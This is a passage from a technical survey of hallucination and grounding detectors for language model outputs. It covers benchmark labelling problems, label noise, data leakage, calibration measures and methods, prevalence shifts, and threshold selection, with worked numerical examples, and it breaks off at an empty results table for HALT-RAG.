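### RAGTruth, FaithBench and LLM-AggreFact

RAGTruth has 17,790 responses, six for each of 2,965 sources. The tasks are answering questions from web passages, describing a restaurant or bar from a structured record and some reviews, and summarising news. Annotators marked the exact words that the source did not support. They found errors in 29% of the answers to questions and 69% of the business descriptions. Some of the errors in the descriptions depend on a convention. If a record left a field such as outdoor seating blank and the response said the business had none, Niu and colleagues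 counted this as an error, but tagged it so that others could decide differently.

FaithBench also marks passages, in summaries by ten language models from eight families. It takes the summaries from Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, mainly choosing those on which existing detectors disagreed. This selection makes good use of expensive annotators, but error rates will be higher than on an ordinary sample of summaries.

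LLM-AggreFact pools existing human-labelled datasets, so it covers more kinds of text than a single dataset could, but its labels follow the rules of several annotation projects.

### Organic and prompted hallucinations

The errors in RAGTruth, FaithBench and TRIVIA+ are organic, meaning that a model made them while attempting its task. The question-answering part of HaluEval uses prompted errors, meaning that a model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was prompted to write a wrong answer to each question. The correct answers are the reference answers from an existing dataset, HotpotQA. This gives 20,000 labelled answers, half of them ungrounded, without anyone having to look for errors.

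Chen and colleagues compared detectors on both kinds. For RAGTruth they used only the question-answering part. The fine-tuned detector was Mistral 7B, which they trained separately on each dataset's own examples:

| Detector | Measure | HaluEval | RAGTruth (questions) | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | F1 | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | F1 | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
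| | AUROC | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | F1 | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| | AUROC | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |

The fine-tuned detector is almost perfect on prompted errors but mediocre on organic ones. F1 differs partly because it rises with the share of ungrounded answers. That share is half in HaluEval, but the published figures imply only about 18% in the RAGTruth test set and 35% in TRIVIA+. With an even split, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 0.78 on RAGTruth and 0.75 on TRIVIA+. Both are still far below the 0.996 on HaluEval, and AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share, shows the same pattern.

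Prompted errors are easier to separate from correct answers because the two were produced differently. In HaluEval, a language model wrote the wrong answers and the right ones came with the questions, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart by style or length without checking the source. The prompted judge's results support this explanation. Its AUROC was no higher on HaluEval than on RAGTruth (0.815 compared with 0.825), which suggests that HaluEval's errors are not much easier to find by comparing the answer with the source. The fine-tuned detector, the only one trained on thousands of HaluEval examples, had a nearly perfect score.

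SelfCheckGPT complicates this account, since it also did much better on HaluEval without training on its labels. It compares an answer with a model's other answers. A deliberately wrong answer differs from the others almost by definition, whereas a model may repeat an organic error each time. HaluEval's sources are also much shorter than TRIVIA+'s, with a median of 321 characters compared with about 2,800. On TRIVIA+, all the detectors did worse when the source was long.

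Chen and colleagues also took vectors for the examples from an entailment model and plotted them with UMAP, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from the correct ones, while the organic errors in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ were mixed in with the grounded answers.

The labels of prompted examples can be wrong too. A model told to write a false answer may write a supported one, and an answer meant to be correct may contain an organic error. Prompted errors are still useful for training where organic ones are scarce, as in the code examples from Kovács and colleagues. But a high score on prompted errors is weak evidence that a detector will catch organic ones.

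### Errors that annotators miss

Two annotators can agree because both overlooked the same error. Niu and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on 91.8% of RAGTruth responses, and 78.8% at the level of marked passages. A third review followed where the two differed considerably. Yet when the company Blue Guardrails re-annotated 408 of those responses to make RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

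Yu and colleagues then re-annotated 2,675 responses, nearly the whole RAGTruth test set. A language model first flagged 1,546 responses where its judgment differed from the original labels. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and discussed their disagreements. They found at least one error in 676 responses that previously had none marked. The new annotation has 1.68 times as many ungrounded responses and 3.1 times as many marked passages as the original. That would raise the ungrounded share of the test set from about 35% to about 60%.

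Some of the new errors are hard to dispute. One source reports that an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the response says "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source names a plaintiff "Joe Doe", which the response changes to the more familiar "John Doe". Yu and colleagues classified 25% of the 3,540 new passages as numerical or logical inconsistencies and 8% as interference from the model's prior knowledge.

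Other cases depend on how strictly one reads. One response calls Turkey "a common route to Syria", while the source says only that it is the easiest place to enter from. Unsupported generalisations like this are the largest category, at 39% of the new passages, and another 18% are inferences stated as fact. The increase therefore includes both errors that were missed before and passages that count as errors only under a stricter standard, and the published counts don't separate the two.

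The method is also biased towards the auditing model's judgement, because reviewers who know that a model has objected to a label may find the objection persuasive. This could favour the detector that Yu and colleagues were testing, which was their own and also relies on a language model. They left the labels unchanged where the auditing model agreed with them, after checking 70 such cases and finding more than 98% correct. With one error in 70, the true error rate could be nearly 8%.

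Even so, missing labels on this scale would change how to interpret earlier results. When a detector flags an error that the annotators overlooked, the flag counts as a false alarm. On the new labels, LettuceDetect had a precision of 90.7% but a recall of only 54.5%. Its F1 was 68.1%, compared with the 79.2% reported for the large version on the original labels. Since its developers trained it on RAGTruth's original labels, it probably learned to accept some of the errors that the annotators had missed.

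### Labels from a language model

Human labels are expensive, so many projects have a language model write them. For HalluRAG, for example, GPT-4o wrote the questions and labelled the answers, and people then verified the labels, according to *LUMINA* (2025), a paper on another detector.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens without verification. They made four noisy versions of the TRIVIA+ labels and measured the same detectors against each:

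- **Language model:** a judge's verdicts replace the human labels, with 74.9% of them matching.
- **Dissenting annotator:** one or more annotators, chosen at random, overrule the final label wherever they disagreed with it.
- **Dissenting labels:** randomly chosen minority votes replace the final labels.
- **Random flips:** labels change at random, whatever the answer.

The last three versions each have 15% wrong labels. These are the F1 scores:

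| Test labels | Judge with three examples | SelfCheckGPT | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.692 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
| Language model | 0.929 | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting annotator | 0.682 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting labels | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.611 | 0.620 |

The judge with three examples seems excellent when measured against labels written by a language model, with an F1 of 0.929 and agreement on 93% of the answers. If the two systems had made their mistakes independently, their accuracy against the human labels would imply agreement on only a little over 60%. They clearly shared most of their mistakes, probably because they were almost the same system. The labels seem to be the verdicts of the same Claude judge without the three examples, since the prompt and the accuracy are the same. The F1 therefore mostly measures how little the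 three examples changed the judge's verdicts.

The fine-tuned Mistral detector's score rose by only 0.045 with the language model's labels. The two detectors are 0.029 apart with human labels and 0.221 apart with the language model's, so language-model labels can distort a ranking as well as inflate the scores.

Random flips have the opposite effect, and the size of the effect is predictable for accuracy. If a detector's true accuracy is A and a share η of the labels flips at random, the expected measured accuracy is

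A(1 − η) + (1 − A)η

The first term covers correct decisions whose labels stay correct, and the second covers wrong decisions that match a flipped label. With 15% of labels flipped, a perfect detector would score 85%. The judge with three examples had a true accuracy of 73.8%, so the same flips should lower its score to 66.7%. Its measured score was 65.6%.

Human disagreement falls between these cases. Replacing labels with those of dissenting annotators barely changed the scores, while randomly chosen dissenting labels lowered F1 by 0.03 to 0.06. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators make such mistakes mainly on hard answers, where the detectors also often err, so some errors cancel out.

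Noisy labels did less damage in training, where the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the type of noise. Random flips lowered F1 as much as any other type, so the experiment doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that noise tied to particular examples, unlike random noise, hinders detection significantly. The drop may be partly due to chance, since the test set had 645 answers.

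### Labels from word overlap

It takes even less effort to compare the output with a reference answer and label it wrong if they share too few words. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) examined this practice for detectors that estimate whether a model's answer is correct. They replaced ROUGE-based labels with labels from GPT-4o mini, which compared each answer with the reference. They report that one detector's AUROC fell by 45.9%.

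The experiment did not test grounding, because its prompts contained a question but no source, and its labels concern whether an answer is correct. The paper calculates the 45.9% drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, by dividing the difference by the lower number. Relative to the original value, the drop is 31%. This was the most extreme case, and it comes from one model (Mistral 7B), one dataset (NQ-Open) and a detector based on the probabilities the model gave its own words. With Llama 3.1 8B, some detectors scored higher on the new labels.

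The reason for the drop does matter for grounding, because it shows how bad labels can favour a bad detector. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reference answer is just "1813", so the overlap score is about 0.15, below the 0.3 needed to count as correct. In another example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the correct answer, "24 episodes", and so counts as correct.

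Long answers therefore tend to be labelled "wrong" under ROUGE, whatever they contain. In the Mistral test on NQ-Open, answer length alone predicted the ROUGE labels with an AUROC of 0.934, but the language model's labels with an AUROC of only 0.634. Any detector whose score rises with length will likewise get a higher AUROC against ROUGE labels, and the scores of several detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* closely followed length.

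The replacement labels can also be wrong. The researchers checked them against human judgments of 200 answers, chosen to include many that the language model and ROUGE labelled differently. The language model agreed with people far more often than ROUGE did, but about a quarter of the answers it put in one of its two classes didn't belong there (a precision of 0.736).

TRIVIA+ also uses ROUGE, but only to select questions, and people labelled the answers. The selection may still leave out subtle errors, which share most of their words with a correct answer. Chen and colleagues looked for such a bias by comparing three detectors' performance on answers with ROUGE scores below 0.01 and on answers with scores between 0.01 and 0.1. Each detector's AUROC differed by about 0.05 or less between the two groups. Two of the three did slightly worse on the group with more overlap, which is consistent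 with such a bias. But both groups lie below the filter's cutoff, so the comparison can't show how detectors would do on the answers the filter removed.

### Splitting the data by source

A test on labelled examples is fair only if the detector hasn't already learned the answers. RAGTruth has six responses for each source, and several models may make the same mistake, such as treating a blank field in a restaurant's record as a "no". If one response with this mistake is in the training data and another is in the test data, the detector can recognise the mistake without comparing the test response with the source. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test examples gets into training.

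Shuffling the responses and setting 15% aside for testing would leave almost every test response sharing its source with a response in the training data. A test response would avoid this only if the other five responses to its source also landed in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.15⁵, or less than one in 10,000. Niu and colleagues avoided the problem by setting aside 450 whole sources, 150 for each task, with all six responses to each. Chen and colleagues also split their training and validation data by source.

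The same rule applies to a calibration set and to the examples in a judge's prompt. Edited versions of an answer should stay on the same side of the split as the original, and an adversarial edit also needs its label rechecked.

A training dataset and a separate test dataset can draw on the same source. RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ both take some of their passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. Anyone who trains on RAGTruth and tests on TRIVIA+ should check for passages that occur in both.

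Test labels can also affect the results after training. For the fine-tuned detector and SelfCheckGPT, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test set, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the scores. The prompted judge gives only a verdict, so it had no threshold to adjust. Its small lead over the fine-tuned detector on TRIVIA+, 0.694 to 0.663, would therefore probably grow if the thresholds were chosen on separate data.

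## Turning scores into probabilities

A score of 0.7 works as a probability only if about 70% of the outputs that get it are really ungrounded. A detector for which this holds at every score is calibrated. Let p̂ be the probability that the detector states for an output, and let U be 1 if the output is ungrounded and 0 if it is grounded. Calibration then means that

P(U = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

for every value p that the detector states. The condition always refers to a particular set of outputs. A detector can be calibrated on a mixture of news summaries and clinical notes although it overstates the risk for one and understates it for the other.

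Ranking outputs for review doesn't require calibrated scores, but deciding which outputs are worth checking does. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as doing a check, an output is worth checking whenever its probability of error is above 5%. This rule is useful only if about 5% of the outputs assigned a 5% probability of error actually contain one.

### Measuring calibration

Take 100 invented outputs, 30 of them ungrounded, grouped by the probability that a detector stated:

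| Stated probability | Outputs | Ungrounded | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the stated probability. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Here all five lie below it, because the detector overstates the risk at every level. Its average stated probability is 0.40, while the prevalence is 0.30.

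Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group or bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |mean stated probability in b − observed share in b|

For the table, this gives (40 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.15) / 100 = 0.10. Real scores rarely take only five values, so researchers usually sort them into ten bins of equal width.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

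Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p̂_i − U_i)²

In the top row, the two ungrounded outputs add 0.9² each and the 38 grounded ones add 0.1² each, for a total of 2.0. The other rows add 3.4, 2.5, 2.9 and 4.2, so the Brier score is 15.0 / 100 = 0.150. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.0125 − 0.0725 + 0.21

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the observed shares differ from the overall prevalence, and is higher when a detector separates risky outputs from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on the prevalence, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7.

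### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a detector assigns a 0.6 probability of being ungrounded to ten outputs, of which eight are ungrounded, and 0.8 to another ten, of which six are ungrounded. If the two groups are in separate bins, the assigned probability differs from the observed share of ungrounded outputs by 0.2 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.2. If a single bin from 0.5 to 1 contains both groups, the average assigned probability and the observed share are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0.

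ECE is also too high in small samples, because random variation produces gaps in either direction and ECE counts them all as positive. If a perfectly calibrated detector states a probability of 0.5 for each of ten outputs, the expected gap is 0.12. For 1,000 outputs, it is about 0.013. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), discussed below, estimated this bias by drawing random labels with exactly the probabilities its detector stated. Even with these labels, the median ECE across its benchmarks was 0.074.

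The most serious weakness of ECE is that a detector can get a low score without using the output. A detector that assigns 0.30 to all 100 outputs in the table has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, compared with 0.845 for the original detector, and its Brier score is worse, at 0.21. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, for ECE and the other calibration measures it examines, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the error, whatever the labels are. For ECE, this is because merging all the bins lets positive and negative gaps cancel, so the total cannot grow.

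Their example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose each case has a different true probability between 1/3 and 2/3. If a predictor outputs these probabilities exactly and each distinct prediction forms its own bin, the observed share in each bin is 0 or 1, so the ECE is at least 1/3. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE that approaches 0 as the sample grows.

Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that removes this incentive. It splits the predictions into two bins at a random boundary, sums the differences between predictions and outcomes in each bin, and squares each sum. It then adds the two squares, divides by the squared sample size, and averages the result over all boundaries. Stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error. But a detector that always states the correct prevalence is calibrated, so any sound calibration measure must give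 it an error near zero in a large sample. Showing that this detector can't tell grounded outputs from ungrounded ones requires a measure that depends on discrimination, such as the Brier score or AUROC.

Detectors close to this extreme do occur in practice. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Two of them sample five answers to each question:

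| Method | What it measures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of the answers across different meanings | 0.083 | 0.527 |
| Self-consistency | Disagreement between the answers | 0.372 | 0.638 |

Semantic entropy had the best calibration of the six, but its AUROC of 0.527 on 600 answers is hard to distinguish from chance. Its original scores ranked the answers slightly worse than chance, so Cherif subtracted them from 1. Self-consistency ranked the answers better, but most of its scores lay between 0.05 and 0.20, where 39% to 69% of the answers were wrong. Scores that are too low are easier to fix than a poor ranking, because labelled examples can show how far to raise them, but raising them all by the same rule doesn't improve the ranking.

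These numbers are not evidence about grounding, because the labels record whether an answer was correct, not whether a source supported it. The questions come from TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge and Natural Questions, and only Natural Questions pairs its questions with a passage.

### Fitting a curve to the scores

With a calibration set, one can fit a function that turns scores into probabilities. The three usual methods differ mainly in how flexible that function is. For a score s between 0 and 1, a convenient starting point is the log-odds, z = log(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 at s = 0.5.

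**Platt scaling**, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for another kind of classifier, fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

p̂ = σ(a·z + b)

The slope a makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and the intercept b moves them all up or down. Fitting finds the values that make the observed labels most likely. For the table above, a = 0.89 and b = −0.73. A stated probability of 0.9 becomes 0.77, 0.5 becomes 0.32, and 0.1 becomes 0.06. ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02, though this was measured on the same outputs that produced the curve.

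With 100 labels, the curve is still uncertain, and the 95% interval for the new value at 0.5 runs from 0.22 to 0.45. With 400 labels in the same proportions, it would run from 0.27 to 0.39. Overfitting is worst when there are few examples and every ungrounded output happens to score higher than every grounded one. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, and every probability becomes 0 or 1. To prevent this, Platt replaced the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets. With ten ungrounded examples, for instance, the target for each is 11/12 instead of 1.

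**Temperature scaling** has a single parameter, T:

p̂ = σ(z / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Temperature scaling helps with a detector that is overconfident in both directions, but not with one whose scores are all too high, because it leaves 0.5 unchanged. For the data in the table, the best temperature is 1.07, and ECE rises from 0.100 to 0.104. Estimating one parameter takes fewer labels than estimating two, but perfect separation is still a problem because it drives the temperature towards 0.

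**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function with as many levels as the data support. If a higher score has a smaller observed share of ungrounded outputs than the score below it, the method merges the two groups. For example, if only three of the ten outputs at 0.7 had been ungrounded, their share of 0.30 would be below the 0.40 at 0.5, so both groups would get 7/20, or 0.35.

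In the actual table the shares already rise, so isotonic regression reproduces them, and the ECE of 0 on these outputs is a result of overfitting. The 0.40 in the middle row comes from four ungrounded outputs out of ten, which is compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. Platt scaling gives a much narrower interval at the same point because it uses all 100 outputs, but it assumes the shape of the curve. With continuous scores, isotonic regression is riskiest at the ends of the score range. If the three highest-scoring examples are all ungrounded, it assigns a probability of 1 to every new output that scores as high.

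| Method | Fitted parameters | Labels, as a rough guide | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Dozens | None |
| Platt scaling | 2 | A hundred or more | None if a is positive |
| Isotonic regression | Up to one per distinct score | About 1,000 | Creates ties |

What counts is the number of labels in the rarer class. A thousand labels at 2% prevalence include only about 20 ungrounded outputs.

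Platt scaling reverses the ranking if the fitted slope is negative, which means the original scores tended to be high where they should have been low. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two outputs but can give them the same probability, which may raise or lower AUROC a little. The ranking can also change when a developer fits a separate curve for each task. The order within each task stays the same, but a summary that used to score higher than an answer to a question may now score lower.

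### How confident is an LLM judge?

An LLM judge's score can come from its token probabilities, a confidence level written in its output, or repeated sampling. None of these scores is automatically calibrated.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested a prompted Qwen2.5 3B judge on RAGTruth, using the token probability of "Yes" as its score. The judge ranked outputs about as well as MiniCheck, but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.239, less than half the 0.517 that flagging every response would have given. Its probabilities must have been far too low for a test set in which 35% of the responses were ungrounded. Platt scaling could correct that without changing the ranking.

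Stated confidence usually refers to the verdict, so it must first be converted to a suspicion score. "Grounded, 90% sure" becomes 0.10, and "ungrounded, 90% sure" becomes 0.90. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, found that models were systematically overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.235 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and GPT-4o mini's had an ECE of 0.394 on HoVER, whose claims require several steps of reasoning. The models judged the claims from memory, without a source, so these figures may not apply to grounding.

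Wang and colleagues reduced these errors to 0.129 and 0.208 by combining token probabilities with a test of the model's reasoning. They prompt the model to explain the claim twice, once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and use an entailment model to measure how much the explanations contradict each other. A model that has learned the relevant facts should give the same ones both times.

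Their token measure, however, is normally the difference between the total probabilities of "true" and "false", not a probability itself, so a model that gives "true" 75% gets a certainty of only 0.5. When the two most likely tokens express the same verdict, the certainty is set to 1. If "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.21, the model is almost evenly split, but its certainty is 1. The ECE may be lower partly because smaller numbers replaced inflated ones, and a simple fit of the stated confidence might also have lowered it.

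Repeated sampling runs the judge several times on the same question and uses the share of "ungrounded" verdicts as the probability. With five samples, the share can take only six values, and its standard error is 0.20 if the judge returns "ungrounded" 70% of the time. For a judge that answers immediately, sampling only approximates the token probability and uses more compute. Sampling adds information when the judge reasons before answering, because the token probability then depends on one line of reasoning, while the samples average over several. Sampling can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

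### A detector trained to be calibrated

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, is meant to work without fitting. The company trained it with reinforcement learning to answer questions about a text with calibrated probabilities rather than prose. Guo and colleagues tested version 1.13.0 on 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception, privacy violations and hallucination. The 7,193 test cases came from five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The main calibration results cover 31 benchmarks on which Jev answered a general yes-or-no question about the failure.

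Jev's ECE was 0.047 over all 31 benchmarks together. Within a single benchmark, the median ECE was 0.168, more than twice the 0.074 expected from small samples alone. In 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the error was larger than chance would plausibly produce. Jev still ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886.

The pooled error is low because errors on different benchmarks cancel. Suppose Jev assigns a failure probability of 0.4 to 100 cases on each of two benchmarks, and 15 cases are failures on one and 65 on the other. The pooled failure rate is 80 out of 200, exactly 0.4, but the probability is off by 0.25 on each benchmark. In the study, Jev's average probability typically differed from a benchmark's actual failure rate by 0.125. The error was largest on social bias, where the average probability was 0.35 and the failure rate was 0.90. The label there recorded any stereotyped difference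 between two texts, which doesn't quite match the general question.

The answer format also affected calibration. The slope from a Platt fit shows whether probabilities are not extreme enough (above 1) or too extreme (below 1). Within a benchmark, the median slope was 1.58 for the yes-or-no question and 0.65 when the same question offered "yes", "no" and "undetermined" as options. A curve fitted to one format would therefore make the other format's calibration worse.

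Only six of the 31 benchmarks concern grounding, and they don't all label the same thing. The outputs come from Llama 3.2 3B:

| Benchmark | Cases | Positives | What the label records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 300 | 158 | GPT-4o's verdict on the response | 0.788 |
| RAGTruth, several turns | 116 | 12 | Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on the conversation | 0.976 |
| LLM-AggreFact, several turns | 148 | 139 | Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on the conversation | 0.617 |
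| LLM-AggreFact A | 150 | 70 | Whether Llama misjudged a claim | 0.755 |
| LLM-AggreFact B | 150 | 65 | Whether Llama misjudged a claim | 0.886 |
| SummEdits | 300 | 129 | Whether Llama misjudged a summary | 0.859 |

In the last three rows, Llama acts as a grounding detector, and Jev has to tell whether Llama's verdict was wrong. The labels for these rows follow from human annotations. The RAGTruth labels come from GPT-4o, which judged new responses written by Llama. Guo and colleagues found unsupported additions that GPT-4o had missed.

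A few labelled cases were enough to choose a better threshold. At the default threshold of 0.5, the median F1 over the 31 benchmarks was 0.706. Choosing the threshold using ten random labelled cases raised it to 0.793, and using 20 raised it to 0.797. The best possible threshold for each benchmark would have given 0.849. Moving the threshold improves the decisions but leaves the probabilities as miscalibrated as before.

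Most of the gain came from failures other than grounding. It was largest on four benchmarks for sycophancy and prompt injection with labels assigned by fixed rules, where Jev ranked cases very well but gave most of them low scores. On the six grounding benchmarks, even a threshold chosen on half of the data raised the median F1 only from 0.722 to 0.734. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, including the last three in the table, a threshold fitted on ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025. The study therefore gives little reason to expect ten labels to improve grounding detection much.

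A probability's distance from 0.5 was more useful. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of the decisions with probabilities farthest from 0.5, median accuracy over all 31 benchmarks rose from 0.793 to 0.933. A system could accept those decisions and send the rest to a person or a more expensive judge. On social bias, however, the most confident decisions were the least accurate.

### When the prevalence changes

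Calibration sets often contain far more ungrounded outputs than ordinary use does, because researchers need enough of them to measure. Probabilities fitted on such a set are too high in use, but Bayes' rule can correct them. Let π be the prevalence in the calibration set, and let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the shares of ungrounded and grounded outputs that get the score s. The fitted probability p then satisfies

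p / (1 − p) = [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose the prevalence changes to π′ but the score still behaves the same way within each class, so that f₁ and f₀ don't change. Only the last factor is different, and dividing the new equation by the old one gives

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A probability of 0.70 fitted at 50% prevalence corresponds to odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. At 5% prevalence, the prior odds fall from 1 to 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. The new odds are therefore 2.33 × 0.053 = 0.123, and the probability is 0.123 / 1.123, or about 0.11.

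Counting outputs gives the same answer. If 14% of ungrounded outputs and 6% of grounded ones get this score, then a set with 500 of each has 70 ungrounded and 30 grounded outputs with the score, so 70% of them are ungrounded. In a set with 50 ungrounded and 950 grounded outputs, the counts are 7 and 57, so only 11% are ungrounded. At this 5% prevalence, an output is more likely than not to be ungrounded only if its fitted probability is above 0.95.

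In Platt scaling, the correction only adds log(0.053) = −2.94 to the intercept b, so the ranking stays the same. Its weakness is that it assumes f₁ and f₀ don't change. This assumption fails if, for example, the errors in ordinary use are subtler than those in the calibration set, which is one of several effects a new domain can have.

The formula also requires the new prevalence, which is usually unknown. Guo and colleagues tried estimating it from unlabelled scores. Their method corrects every probability using an initial guess at the prevalence, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing much. This made Jev's decisions worse, with median F1 falling from 0.706 to 0.571 when they assumed that Jev's probabilities corresponded to a prevalence of 50%, and to 0.690 when they assumed 34%, Jev's average probability over all the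 benchmarks.

They conclude only that the mismatch is not a single shift in prevalence that can be inferred from the scores. A likely cause is that the method takes low scores as evidence that failures are rare. Suppose half of the outputs are ungrounded, and a detector gives each of those 0.4 and each grounded output 0.1. A threshold of 0.25 would separate them perfectly. But the average score is 0.25, so the method, starting from 50%, lowers its estimate of the ungrounded share to 25%, then 11%, then 4%, and ends near zero, where it flags nothing.

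Some of Jev's results look much like this. On a prompt-injection benchmark where 46% of the cases were failures, its AUROC was 0.953 but its F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.095. Knowing the true prevalence would not have solved the problem either, because the formula only corrects probabilities that were right at the old prevalence. In the invented example, the true and assumed prevalences are both 50%, so the formula would leave the miscalibrated scores unchanged.

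Instead of guessing, a developer can label outputs from the new setting, keep the fitted slope and re-estimate only the intercept. This takes fewer labels than fitting a new curve, but ten will often be too few, because at 5% prevalence a random sample of ten outputs has a 60% chance of containing no ungrounded output.

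## Choosing a threshold and what can be guaranteed

### Thresholds from costs

If a detector's scores are calibrated probabilities, the costs of its errors determine the threshold. Let p be the probability that an output is ungrounded, C_miss the cost of passing an ungrounded output, and C_false the cost of flagging a grounded one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the output then has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss, which rearranges to

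p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss causes nine times as much loss as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. If every flag takes the same review time, whether or not it is right, the threshold is instead the loss from a review divided by the loss from a miss. For the same ratio, that is 1/9, or about 0.11.

The 100 invented outputs used earlier to measure calibration, 30 of them ungrounded, show what miscalibrated probabilities can cost. Costs are in units of one false alarm, with a miss costing nine:

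| Flag from stated probability | Observed share at that score | Misses (of 30) | False alarms (of 70) | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 70 | 0.46 | 70 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 2 | 32 | 0.62 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 6 | 16 | 0.69 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 15 | 5 | 0.60 | 140 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the stated probabilities cause everything to be flagged, and the cost is 70. After calibration, the lowest group has a probability of 0.05, so it passes and the cost falls to 50, the lowest in the table.

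### Thresholds from F1 or a fixed error rate

Many papers choose the threshold with the highest F1, which is 0.5 in the table. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of the number of flags and the number of ungrounded outputs. Flagging one more output that has probability p of being ungrounded adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. The threshold that maximises F1 for a calibrated detector is therefore half the highest F1 it can reach, here about 0.34. By the cost rule, this threshold is right if a miss is 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. Maximising F1 thus weights misses relative to false alarms by a ratio that depends on the detector and the data, not on the application.

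A developer can instead cap one error rate and accept the resulting value of the other. Keeping the false-alarm rate to 10% or less means flagging only outputs that score at least 0.9, which misses half of the ungrounded outputs. Keeping the miss rate to 10% or less means flagging outputs that score at least 0.3, which gives a false-alarm rate of 46%. Estimating either rate requires labelled examples of only one class, and neither rate changes if only the prevalence of ungrounded outputs changes.

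All of these rules make the detector look better than it is if the same outputs are used to choose the threshold and to measure the errors. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 20 ungrounded test outputs. The measured miss rate is then necessarily zero. But another ungrounded output is as likely as any of the 20 to have the lowest score among the 21, so the expected miss rate is 1/21, or 4.8%. Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 also overstates performance, because the best of several noisy values tends to be too high. Using separate labels for the two steps removes this bias but not the noise, and choosing a threshold on ten labels improved Jev little on grounding.

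### HALT-RAG, a calibrated ensemble

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) combines calibration with a threshold rule. It uses two existing entailment models, without retraining them, to compare the source and the answer in windows of 320 tokens. A small classifier takes the highest and average entailment scores and simple measures such as text length and word overlap. Goswami and Kurra train it on four fifths of the data, score the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth until every example has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. They fit Platt scaling to these scores for question answering, and isotonic regression for summaries and dialogue. They then choose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with precision of at least 0.70.

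The results are for HaluEval, and the false-alarm rates follow from the other published figures:

| Task | Threshold | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
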